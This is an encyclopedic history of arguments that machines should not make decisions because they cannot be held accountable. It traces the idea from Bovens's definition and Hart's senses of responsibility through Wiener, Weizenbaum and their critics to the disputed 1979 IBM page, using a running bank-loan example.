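# A History of Arguments from Accountability against Delegating Decisions to Machines

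## What it means to answer for a decision

Arguments from accountability are objections to letting machines make certain decisions, on the ground that a machine cannot answer for the consequences. They differ from the more familiar worry that machines decide badly. Such a critic may grant that a program predicts loan repayments better than anyone in the bank, and still hold that it should not make the final decision. Critics have raised the objection since 1950, against medical programs, missile warning systems, weapons and automated government decisions. By 2026 they were also raising it against AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as buying things, writing to people or running code.

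Writers often treat five different arguments under this heading as one, but a fact that refutes one of them may not affect another. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A woman asks her bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. A program scores her application and refuses it, and the letter goes out the same afternoon without any employee opening the file. The refusal is a mistake, because she would have repaid the money.

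### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the current writing on accountable AI borrows its definition from Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The article treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

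Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes publishing information, because nobody in particular has to examine what is published, and it excludes control, because a manager can give orders without anyone having to explain anything. Bovens also insists that the actor face possible consequences, such as a ruined reputation, even if none follow. Without that possibility, the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any power to punish, and because a forum may reward as well as blame.

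Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of accountability in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to grant in 1215. Twenty-five barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he gave none, the barons could enforce the charter by armed force.

In the loan case, the bank is an actor. The woman can write and ask for an explanation, but she can threaten little more than to take her business elsewhere, so the main forums are the courts, the financial regulator and, inside the bank, the board. The program has no place in any of these relationships, since it owes nobody an explanation and has nothing to lose.

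### Responsibility and liability

People use "responsible" to mean several different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his distinctions to computers. Causal responsibility means only that something brought about a result, as a frost can be responsible for a lost harvest. The program is responsible for the refusal in this sense. Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, also depends on being able to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and act on that reasoning.

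Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. It usually requires fault, meaning that someone acted in a way that made the harm inappropriately likely, and harm of that sort then happened. Strict liability does not require fault, so a company must pay for the damage its product does even if everyone in the company took proper care.

Moral responsibility, liability and accountability do not always occur together. A programmer who typed a wrong figure into the scoring formula may be morally responsible for the refusal even if no forum ever learns her name. The bank may be liable even if nobody in it was careless. Accountability is partly the procedure for finding out who is responsible or liable. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says it includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. That is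 why the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommended keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate. If the bank sends the woman a cheque but tells her nothing, it has discharged its liability without accounting for its decision.

### Advising and deciding

Delegating a decision means giving another person or a machine the power to settle it. A program that only recommends does not have that power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegating not only splits a job into parts but also hands over authority and assigns responsibility, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

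Lenders often use the same program to decide some applications and advise on others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes this practice in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on refusal notices. A score alone may settle the clear cases, while a person judges applications in a "gray band". The CFPB tells the lender to draw its stated reasons for a refusal from whichever stage produced it, or from both stages if the application fell in the band.

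Putting a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the machine's decision before it takes effect, may not reduce the machine to an adviser. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A loan officer who confirms every refusal a program proposes has only formal authority. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that managers consult can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though the managers still sign off on the decision. Earlier research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also found that AI suggestions affect what people write and the opinions they express, even when those people have the last word.

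Some arrangements fall between full delegation and approval of each case. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the power to override a computer case by case from the power to override it through periodic review. A bank might let its program refuse loans all year and examine the pattern every January. This provides some oversight, but someone who needed the money in March would have to wait ten months for the review.

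### The basic argument

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. Only something that can answer for a decision may make it, where the decision is of a certain kind.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
3. So a machine may not make decisions of that kind.

The best-known version of the argument is a short statement on a page from IBM dated 1979. The argument is valid if "answer for" means the same thing in both premises. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether it does.

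Whether a machine can answer for a decision depends on what answering means. If it means producing an explanation when asked, current language models do this routinely, although a fluent explanation need not be a true account of how the decision came about. If it means undergoing consequences that matter to the one who undergoes them, the claim that a machine cannot answer is much stronger. Philosophers have also disagreed about whether computers can be morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel argued in 1985 that computers could be responsible for their decisions, while John Snapper held in the same year that a computer may choose deliberately but cannot regret, and so cannot be morally responsible. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats accountability as a design problem and aims to identify what an autonomous agent would need to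 count as accountable.

Most practical replies dispute the other premise, that whatever makes a decision must also answer for it. Kun describes accountable AI as an arrangement in which a forum questions a responsible party about the AI, judges what the AI did, and imposes sanctions that can lead to changes in the AI. On that view, the bank answers for the decision and the program need not. Anyone who rejects this reply has to say what is lost when a machine decides and someone else answers, and the five arguments differ on what that is.

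The qualifier "of a certain kind" is needed because nobody objects to letting a thermostat control the heating. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that bear on how freely to delegate it, including how severe a failure would be and whether anyone can undo the effects. A loan refusal falls in the middle on both. The bank can reverse it the next week, but by then the seller may have found another buyer.

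### Five arguments

The **sanction argument** is that machines should not decide because nobody can punish, sue or shame them. It is the version people give first. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, one of whom, an engineering manager, said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The study treats the point as partly one of logic, since a sanction cannot affect something that is unable to understand or experience consequences.

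The sanction argument would fail if a machine did mind being punished, but making the bank liable also answers most of it. Kun holds that the purpose of sanctions is to steer future behaviour, and he adds a last step to the usual account of accountability, in which the AI gets an update. If a court fines the bank, and the bank corrects the program to avoid a second fine, the sanction has achieved that purpose without the program feeling anything. One of the professors whom Nguyen and colleagues quote compared the case to a dog bite, for which people sue the owner. Liability doesn't help if the bank treats fines as a running cost and changes nothing, and it doesn't satisfy people who believe that punishment should fall on whoever made the decision because it is deserved.

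Compensation is a weaker answer to the **gap argument**, which is that no human would be fairly responsible for the harm. Suppose the program learned a pattern from past loans that nobody foresaw, although its developers tested it carefully and the bank followed every rule. Strict liability can still make the bank pay, but paying does not make anyone blameworthy. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody can fairly be held responsible. It differs from the related problem of many hands, in which some people may be to blame but are hard to identify because so many contributed to the outcome.

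The argument fails if somebody knew enough and had enough control to be blamed fairly. For example, the head of lending may have known how many good customers the program would turn away and set the cut-off anyway. The argument also fails if nobody ought to be blamed. Human loan officers made honest mistakes too, and few people thought somebody had to be blamed for each one. Another reply draws on Bovens, who notes that a forum can call an organisation to account as a single actor without establishing which official did what. Whether a company can bear moral blame, as opposed to having to pay money, is disputed. This approach was also more limited for governments, because most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal penalties when Bovens wrote.

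Nguyen and colleagues go further than most and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries. But they concede that changing the arrangement could make it possible again. This implies that the lack of accountability lies at least as much in how people set up the machine's work as in the machine.

The **excuse argument** assumes that somebody is rightly to blame, and the worry is that they will use the machine to escape that blame, as when a clerk says, "The system won't let me." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why this works so well: the computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, people readily attribute intentions to it, and it does a job once done by a person who could take the blame. Once people blame the computer, they may see no need to look into what the humans involved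 did. A critic cannot make both the excuse argument and the gap argument about the same harm, because the gap argument assumes that nobody is to blame.

The claim that people use machines as an excuse is about behaviour, so evidence about behaviour could refute it. A fair test would compare this excuse with the ones managers already use, such as blaming subordinates, committees or head office. Rules can also make the excuse worthless. If the law holds the bank liable whatever its program did, the bank gains nothing in court by blaming the program. But the manager who chose the cut-off may still be able to use the excuse inside the bank, by telling the board that the model produced the number.

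Holding someone liable does almost nothing to answer the **reasons argument**, which is that people affected by a machine's decision would get no reasons they could examine and contest. The woman may care more about learning why she was refused than about compensation, and she may need to know why before she can show that the refusal was wrong. The argument would fail if the program, or someone at the bank who understands it, gave her true and usable reasons.

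How fully she gets such reasons depends on where she lives. In the United States, under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender may not simply tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must disclose the principal factors that actually counted, but under the CFPB commentary it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The letter may give "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, and must give "age of automobile" if that was a real reason, even when its bearing on her creditworthiness is obscure. She can check such a reason for accuracy, but it is harder to argue with. The rules are no more generous when a person makes the judgement, since the lender need only name factors that the person actually reviewed.

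European law requires more. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person affected by an automated credit assessment has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made. The case began when an Austrian telephone operator refused someone a contract, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. A directive that applies from 20 November 2026 adds a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that this right lets applicants ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Spain had not passed the necessary reform by 20 November, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported. The strength of the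 reasons argument can therefore differ between countries even when the same program is used.

The **authority argument** is that some decisions belong to a person who holds an office and answers to the public for it. It hardly applies to the woman's case, because a private bank holds no public office. It would have more force if a government agency that lends to students used the program. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain of delegation in which voters give power to representatives, who pass much of it to ministers, who pass much of that to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. A software company that agreed to pay for every wrong refusal would still not be a link in this chain, because no parliament appointed it and voters cannot remove it.

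Still, the chain shows that many unelected people already exercise public authority. If a minister can question the people who run the program, change its rules and defend them in parliament, critics need another reason to say that the machine has taken over the office. For a loan, there may be no such reason. For a criminal sentence or an order to kill, however, some critics hold that the office-holder must judge the particular case in person. No improvement in the machine would answer this objection, but it would fail if the purpose of the office allowed someone else to do the judging.

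### How such an argument can fail

An argument can be sound when it is made and fail later because one of its premises stops being true. Before lenders had to give reasons, a critic could truthfully object that applicants got none, but that objection fails once a lender gives good ones. Another argument may have a premise that is still true but a conclusion that never followed from it. Nobody can jail a bank's program today any more than in 1950, but the possibility of jailing the decider was not what made loan decisions acceptable before, so this does not show that the program must not decide.

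An argument has held up if its premises are still true and its conclusion still follows from them. Often the premises support only a weaker conclusion than the one the author drew. If the woman received no reason that she could contest, the bank owes her one, and should perhaps stop using a program if it cannot give such reasons for the program's decisions. It does not follow that a loan officer has to make the decision.

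## Wiener and Weizenbaum on handing responsibility to machines, 1950–1976

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the first people to warn against leaving moral choices to computers. He founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of prediction to make anti-aircraft fire more accurate, and afterwards he publicly refused to do more military work. He presented his warning to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) and developed it in two later works.

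### Responsibility that comes back

In a 1948 *Le Monde* review of an earlier book by Wiener, a Dominican friar named Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a state apparatus that would gather data on whole populations and work out the best political decisions. Wiener answered that any such machine was far too crude to control humanity by itself. He was more afraid that some people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised them.

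The revised edition uses two old stories to illustrate the danger of delegating decisions. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a magic paw for a sum of money and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is just as literal-minded, and that people should not let it decide their conduct unless they have first examined how it works and know that it will act on principles they accept. He compared a machine that learns to the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owner would have. With either kind, he wrote, a man who throws his responsibility on the machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind".

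That image implies that a person who delegates a choice between good and evil still bears full responsibility for it, which Wiener also states outright, and that he will suffer for it, as the father did. The first claim can be true when the second is false. In the loan case, a head of lending who carelessly lets a bad program refuse good customers may be to blame, but the applicant goes without the money. Warning delegators that carelessness will hurt them does little to protect her.

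Wiener applied the point to organizations as well as computers. He wrote that when government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations use people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that the parts are made of flesh and blood. If he was right, replacing the machine with a person may achieve nothing unless that person is free to judge each case. A clerk who may only apply the scoring table gives an applicant no more of a hearing than the program would.

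### Criticism that comes too late

In the book, Wiener's safeguard was to examine the machine before relying on it. A decade later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave reasons to doubt that this would be enough. He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, which many took to mean that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

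His main counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. Such programs give numerical weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning version also stops periodically to review past games and look for the weights that best distinguish wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the IBM program could beat the man who had written it. Wiener argued that this kind of programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

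The machine's speed made oversight harder. Wiener granted that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine did, but if understanding it took longer than the machine's task, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An overseer who was able to stop the machine might also not know when to do so. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, could go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

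Late criticism is still of some use for accountability, since a forum normally questions an actor after the event. The factory owner can explain himself to his creditors. But late criticism cannot prevent the harm, and in the case that worried Wiener most, there might be nobody left to hold an inquiry. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would be used to program the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's actual aims, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation.

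Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel held that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion as well.

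Samuel was right that his program had no purposes of its own, but Wiener's argument did not depend on its having any. Samuel also conceded a good deal by using the word "derived", because a result can follow strictly from a person's instructions without that person having foreseen it. He had specified how the program would adjust its weights without knowing which weights it would end up with.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about who is to blame than it seemed. If the machine has no will, the blame has to fall on people, as Wiener had said in 1950. But Samuel made it look too easy to identify those people. He traced every intention to the programmer, although someone else often decides to use the program and for what purpose.

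Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that some problems that then seemed to need human intelligence "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, said that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Computers had by then done a great deal of good, which counts against any forecast of general disaster. But that has no bearing on whether people who delegate remain responsible, and it is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, where a single failure could have caused such a disaster.

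### Automating to escape blame

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener described a type of engineer or manager he called the gadget worshiper, who admires machines because they are free of human limitations. He thought such people also turned to machines to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision, though he admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any concrete case. They could place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they could not question, or on a device that they did not fully understand but that seemed objective.

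Wiener compared handing decisions to machines with other ways people avoid responsibility. Shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first. Firing squads are given some blank cartridges so that each soldier can believe he fired a blank. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and whom Israel executed in 1962, said in his defence that he was obeying orders. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

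These cases bear differently on the excuse argument. The blank cartridge only eases the soldiers' consciences, because everyone knows that the squad killed the prisoner. A court rejected Eichmann's excuse, so his case fits Wiener's earlier claim that responsibility comes back. The castaways may not be making an excuse, since a lottery is also a fair way to choose between people with equal claims. A bank might likewise adopt a scoring program because it wants to treat applicants consistently. The choice to automate is therefore poor evidence of a wish to escape blame, and Wiener had no evidence of how common that wish was. Experiments on whether people act less honestly when they can delegate to a machine came only decades later.

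Wiener also observed in the same chapter that the gadget worshiper is delighted with his new subordinate because it never talks back and, if his purposes are morally doubtful, will never reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". A clerk whose manager tells him to refuse everyone from a certain street might object, resign or go to a newspaper, whereas a program of the 1960s would carry out the instruction. Whatever the motive, replacing the clerk with a program therefore removed a possible check on the manager and a witness whom an inquiry could have questioned afterwards.

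Wiener accepted the use of computers, but he wanted people to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave to the computer whatever suited it. In a translation office, for example, he would have kept an expert linguist to correct and teach the machine, because even a small error could do great damage if an important policy depended on the text.

Wiener applied a similar division to nuclear weapons in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, in which the computer would advise the person making the decision. He said that people who let the machine decide how it should be used were guilty of laziness or cowardice. They needed systems to show them what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it. However, his own objection to war games still applies to such a system, because a game that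 measures victory badly will also mislead a person who relies on its results.

### Systems without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that Wiener's prediction about late criticism had already come true. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science* twelve years later, Weizenbaum (1972) applied the prediction to systems that governments and armies were using.

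Weizenbaum began with two programs he did not object to. Dendral contained more knowledge of chemistry than many people with doctorates in the subject have, and Mathlab did the same for applied mathematics. Both were based on explicit theories. If a user thought one of Mathlab's answers was wrong and had ruled out a programming error, the user must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory.

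Many of the programs that managers relied on, above all in government and the military, had no such basis. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", and his examples were the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built these systems, often over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or were working on something else. So people began to depend on it just when no single person or small team could still understand how it worked.

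Weizenbaum concluded that the systems made decisions by rules and criteria that no one knew explicitly. He also concluded that the rules became almost impossible to change, because anyone who substantially modified a system without understanding it was likely to stop it working. This had already happened with the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them for anyone to get rid of them.

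Weizenbaum concluded that policy makers had given up their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while imagining that they still made policy. Worse, "responsibility has altogether evaporated", because no human was responsible for the machine's output and nobody had any basis on which to challenge it. His father used to invoke the ultimate authority by telling him, "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values, and agree or disagree. He argued that the Pentagon's systems had no author whose values could be inferred and judged in this way.

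Part of Weizenbaum's argument is a good early version of the reasons argument. If nobody knows by what criteria a system picked a village as a target, nobody can explain the choice to a court, the survivors or the general in command. The problem arose because nobody could understand the systems Weizenbaum described as a whole or safely change them. The programmers' departure alone would not have caused it, since a judge can still read a century-old statute, and a parliament can amend it, even though the people who drafted it are all dead.

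How far that was true depends on what a person needs to understand. Rosenberg (1980), one of Weizenbaum's students, pointed out in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that incomprehensibility, unlike the colour of an orange, depends on who is trying to understand the system. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. A general could learn, for example, that a targeting program ignored how many civilians lived nearby without following every line of it. Rosenberg still doubted that better programming methods would make systems comprehensible. They could make a program more orderly, but they did little to clarify how people had chosen the problem and designed the larger system around it.

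Weizenbaum had a weaker case for saying that nobody was responsible. He mentioned Vietnam only in passing, without naming an official or a raid, so a reader cannot check who knew what. But people had ordered the targeting system, kept it in use, and sent aircraft to the places it selected. He also wrote that a bomber pilot is "not responsible for burned children" because the pilot never sees them. Distance may explain why a pilot feels no guilt, but few people would accept it as an excuse.

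Weizenbaum took the opposite view a little later in the same article, writing that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences". He thought it thoroughly immoral to plead that someone else would do the work anyway. He recalled that a programming error had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, and warned that a similar mistake in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He therefore argued that scientists had a heavy responsibility to make the limitations of their systems clear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility had literally evaporated.

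### Whether responsibility returns or vanishes

Wiener wrote that responsibility comes back to the person who tries to hand it over, while Weizenbaum wrote that it disappears. Weizenbaum evidently saw no conflict, since he quoted Wiener at length as having foreseen the problem. The two statements are compatible if they are about different things. Wiener's is about who deserves blame, while Weizenbaum's is most plausible as a claim about accountability, that nobody can explain the decision when asked. A general may deserve blame for relying on a target list even though no inquiry can discover why a particular village was on it.

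Wiener's and Weizenbaum's claims conflict if Weizenbaum meant that nobody could fairly be blamed, which would make his claim a form of the gap argument. Suppose an officer takes over a targeting office in 1971. His predecessors bought the system, the programmers have gone, and nobody can tell him its rules. It would be unfair to blame him for not knowing that the system had misclassified a market as a supply depot. But he can fairly be blamed for sending the bombers when he knows that neither he nor anyone else can check the system's choices. Wiener's claim therefore holds only in part, since the officer answers for relying on the system but perhaps not for the particular mistake. Anyone who thinks somebody ought to bear the blame for the mistake itself will still see a gap.

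This defence of Wiener assumes that the officer could have done without the system. Weizenbaum doubted that people always could, arguing that beyond a certain threshold they depend too heavily on such systems to abandon them. If the officer had no alternative, some of the blame belongs to those who made his service so dependent, and if they could not have foreseen the result, that share may belong to no one. Whether responsibility returns to a system's users therefore has to be judged case by case, and depends largely on whether they were still able to refuse to use it. Weizenbaum hoped that they were, and called the belief that individuals are powerless against technology a self-fulfilling dream "from which we must awaken".

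### A different objection in 1976

Weizenbaum is now better known for his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and he was dismayed by how readily its users believed in it. In a sentence from the book quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he says that we should not now give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", because we do not now have any way of making them wise. This objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

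But the book also claims that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists even if they get the answers right. No improvement in computers could refute this claim, which the philosopher James Moor criticised three years later. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) reminded McCarthy that the book says he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might attain. He held that this intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer must learn about the world in a different way from a human being.

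Weizenbaum defended the point by considering a psychotherapy program that did "cure" its patients. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, he replied, and he asked what harm it does in the process. He argued that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient in order to cut into living flesh, but should still, at some level, see a whole person. The patient must never be encouraged to regard himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would necessarily encourage this, and that the resulting image of humanity would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

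Weizenbaum's objection here no longer concerns who answers for a decision. It would still apply if a hospital took full responsibility for the program, compensated patients for its mistakes and explained every recommendation. It is closest to the authority argument, which also requires a person to do the judging. But that argument rests on what an office-holder owes the public, and a psychiatrist in private practice holds no public office. The objection also includes a prediction that people treated by a program will come to see themselves as objects. Weizenbaum presented this as a fear and a belief, and evidence from patients could show it to be false.

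### McCarthy's and Buchanan's replies

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of the book. He identified five main points in it. Weizenbaum answered each one but accepted only one as his own, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. McCarthy had observed that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. They differed over tasks that somebody ought to do. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people, except objections inspired by "new left" politics.

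Weizenbaum rejected the other four points as misreadings. He had not said that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans, or that science had given people a wrong view of life. He had argued that any system of thought, science included, gives an impoverished view when people treat it as the only legitimate one. He answered the charge that he denied science was the main source of knowledge by asking whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were his own. McCarthy's fifth point was that the book called certain people and institutions bad. Weizenbaum replied that he thought some of his colleagues irresponsible, especially when they addressed lay audiences, but not bad. He did consider the Department of Defense bad on the whole.

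McCarthy's case for judging a therapy program by its results is stronger than Weizenbaum allowed. Someone who is suffering and cannot get an appointment with a human therapist has a good reason to want a program that works, and Weizenbaum offered her no alternative. But as Weizenbaum argued, the number of patients a program cures cannot settle whether a cure is all that matters.

McCarthy also called one sentence in the book "menacing". In it, Weizenbaum claimed that people with a firm sense of their own identity do not need to ask how to act, and McCarthy thought that applying this to a particular case would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, since people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions. His reply addresses the objection about a priesthood, but it does not explain how anyone else could question a person who acts on private conviction.

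Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, raised this difficulty in a more sympathetic review. He had helped to create Dendral, one of the two programs that Weizenbaum had praised in 1972. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) noted that Weizenbaum urges scientists to refuse work when their "inner voice" tells them it is wrong. Buchanan remarked that we do not necessarily feel safer knowing that someone has consulted his conscience, since we do not know what it tells him. Weizenbaum even asks why anyone should have to explain a decision to halt dangerous research. Buchanan replied that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists do not explain their own. Weizenbaum had complained that nobody could examine the reasons behind a machine's decisions, yet he was now suggesting that he need not give reasons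 for his own.

Buchanan reduced the book to a short argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot put into a language; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. He found the first premise too vague to apply, since it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. He added that, taken to extremes, this view would make the worst human decision maker preferable to the best program.

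Buchanan conceded much of what Weizenbaum had said about practice, including that programs were hard to understand and that managers of many kinds had given up some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought the remedy was better managers and better programs. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. He also thought a program becomes less dangerous if it can show how it reached its solution and people can question it about its assumptions. He preferred Wiener's division of labour to Weizenbaum's prohibitions, and asked how a program could give a manager "enough information that he can accept responsibility for its output". He was working on that question himself in the medical program MYCIN.

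His question turned an objection to computers into a requirement that designers could try to meet, but it left open how much information is enough. Wiener's 1960 paper gives part of the answer. The information must reach the manager while he can still act, and it must indicate when he should. It need not cover every step, since managers also answer for employees whose thoughts they cannot read. But no program could make a manager willing to override it, and one who wants an excuse will not ask it any questions. An explanation that satisfies the manager also does not help the person affected by the decision unless the manager has to pass it on.

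The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, agreed with Weizenbaum that human compassion and judgement depend on a lifetime of being human, and he warned against neglecting "the human responsibility for moral decisions". But he also wanted programs to grow more complex than any author could have written in detail, and he suggested another basis for relying on them. He argued that people should treat such a program as an experiment and let experience show whether it worked, rather than trust it because its designers were clever.

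On this view, a manager could responsibly use a program he did not understand if it had a good record, much as doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they act. A bank can build part of such a record by counting how many of its borrowers repay, although it never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid. No such record exists for a nuclear launch. As Wiener had pointed out in 1964, nobody has experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there are no experts to check the machine's judgement against their own.

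## The IBM rule and Moor's reply, 1979

The best-known statement of the argument from accountability is a single page that reads, in large capitals, "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". People usually present it as a 1979 rule from IBM, then the leading computer manufacturer.

### Where the page came from

The evidence for that description is thin. The software developer Simon Willison asked on Twitter in June 2024 whether anyone knew the source, and collected the answers in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). He believes the image first appeared online in February 2017, when the user @bumblebike posted it and said it came from an internal IBM training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who had looked into the matter, told Willison that someone had found the page while going through their father's work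 documents. In December 2021 @bumblebike wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. An inquiry at a retirees' club had not helped because few people of the right age were left.

Wareing had also written to IBM's corporate archive, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing. This is only weak evidence against the story, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But only one person's account dates the page and identifies it as IBM training material. Without the rest of the document, nobody can tell what its author meant by a management decision, or whether anyone at IBM ever followed the rule.

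Later writers have often sounded more certain. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes the page as a slide from an IBM presentation and cites a tweet from an MIT laboratory. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), on IBM's own website, attributes the words to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", although IBM's archive could not find them. In *Beyond Accountability?* (2025), the former Bank of England economist Daniel Davies more cautiously calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down".

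The page became famous in the 2020s. Werdmuller (2024), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, called it more relevant than ever, and Willison thought it could not be more appropriate to the new age of AI. The page is therefore much better evidence of what worried people in the 2020s than of what anyone believed in 1979.

### The missing premise

The page states only one premise of the basic argument, that a machine cannot be held accountable for a decision. The unstated premise is that whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it. Few businesses act as if they believe this. A bakery's stock system may order more flour whenever supplies run low, and hardly anyone thinks the bakery is acting improperly.

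The weaker premise that somebody must be accountable for every management decision is easier to accept. But it doesn't justify banning machines from making those decisions, because a person can answer for what a machine decides, just as a baker can answer for the flour he uses. A critic who relies on this premise must also show that when a machine decides, either nobody can answer for the result or nobody will. That depends on how the organisation works, and may differ from one bank to another.

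Trystan Goetze, the philosopher who wrote the Blog of the APA article, makes an argument of this kind. If a human adviser refuses someone a loan, the applicant can ask for the reasons and, if they are poor, complain to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. A computer may give no reasons, and the applicant may not know where to complain. Goetze points out that this problem remains even with the most accurate system, since it may still make mistakes.

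Yet Goetze does not infer that computers must never decide, and even grants that loan applications could be easy to automate. Goetze concludes that the developers and the bank's staff should take responsibility for what the system does, much as parents do for a child who has caused damage. They should explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes, repair what they can, and replace it if nobody can explain it. The comparison is a little too lenient on the bank, because parents do not design their children or choose them from a supplier. A bank that buys a bad program may deserve blame of a kind that a parent does not.

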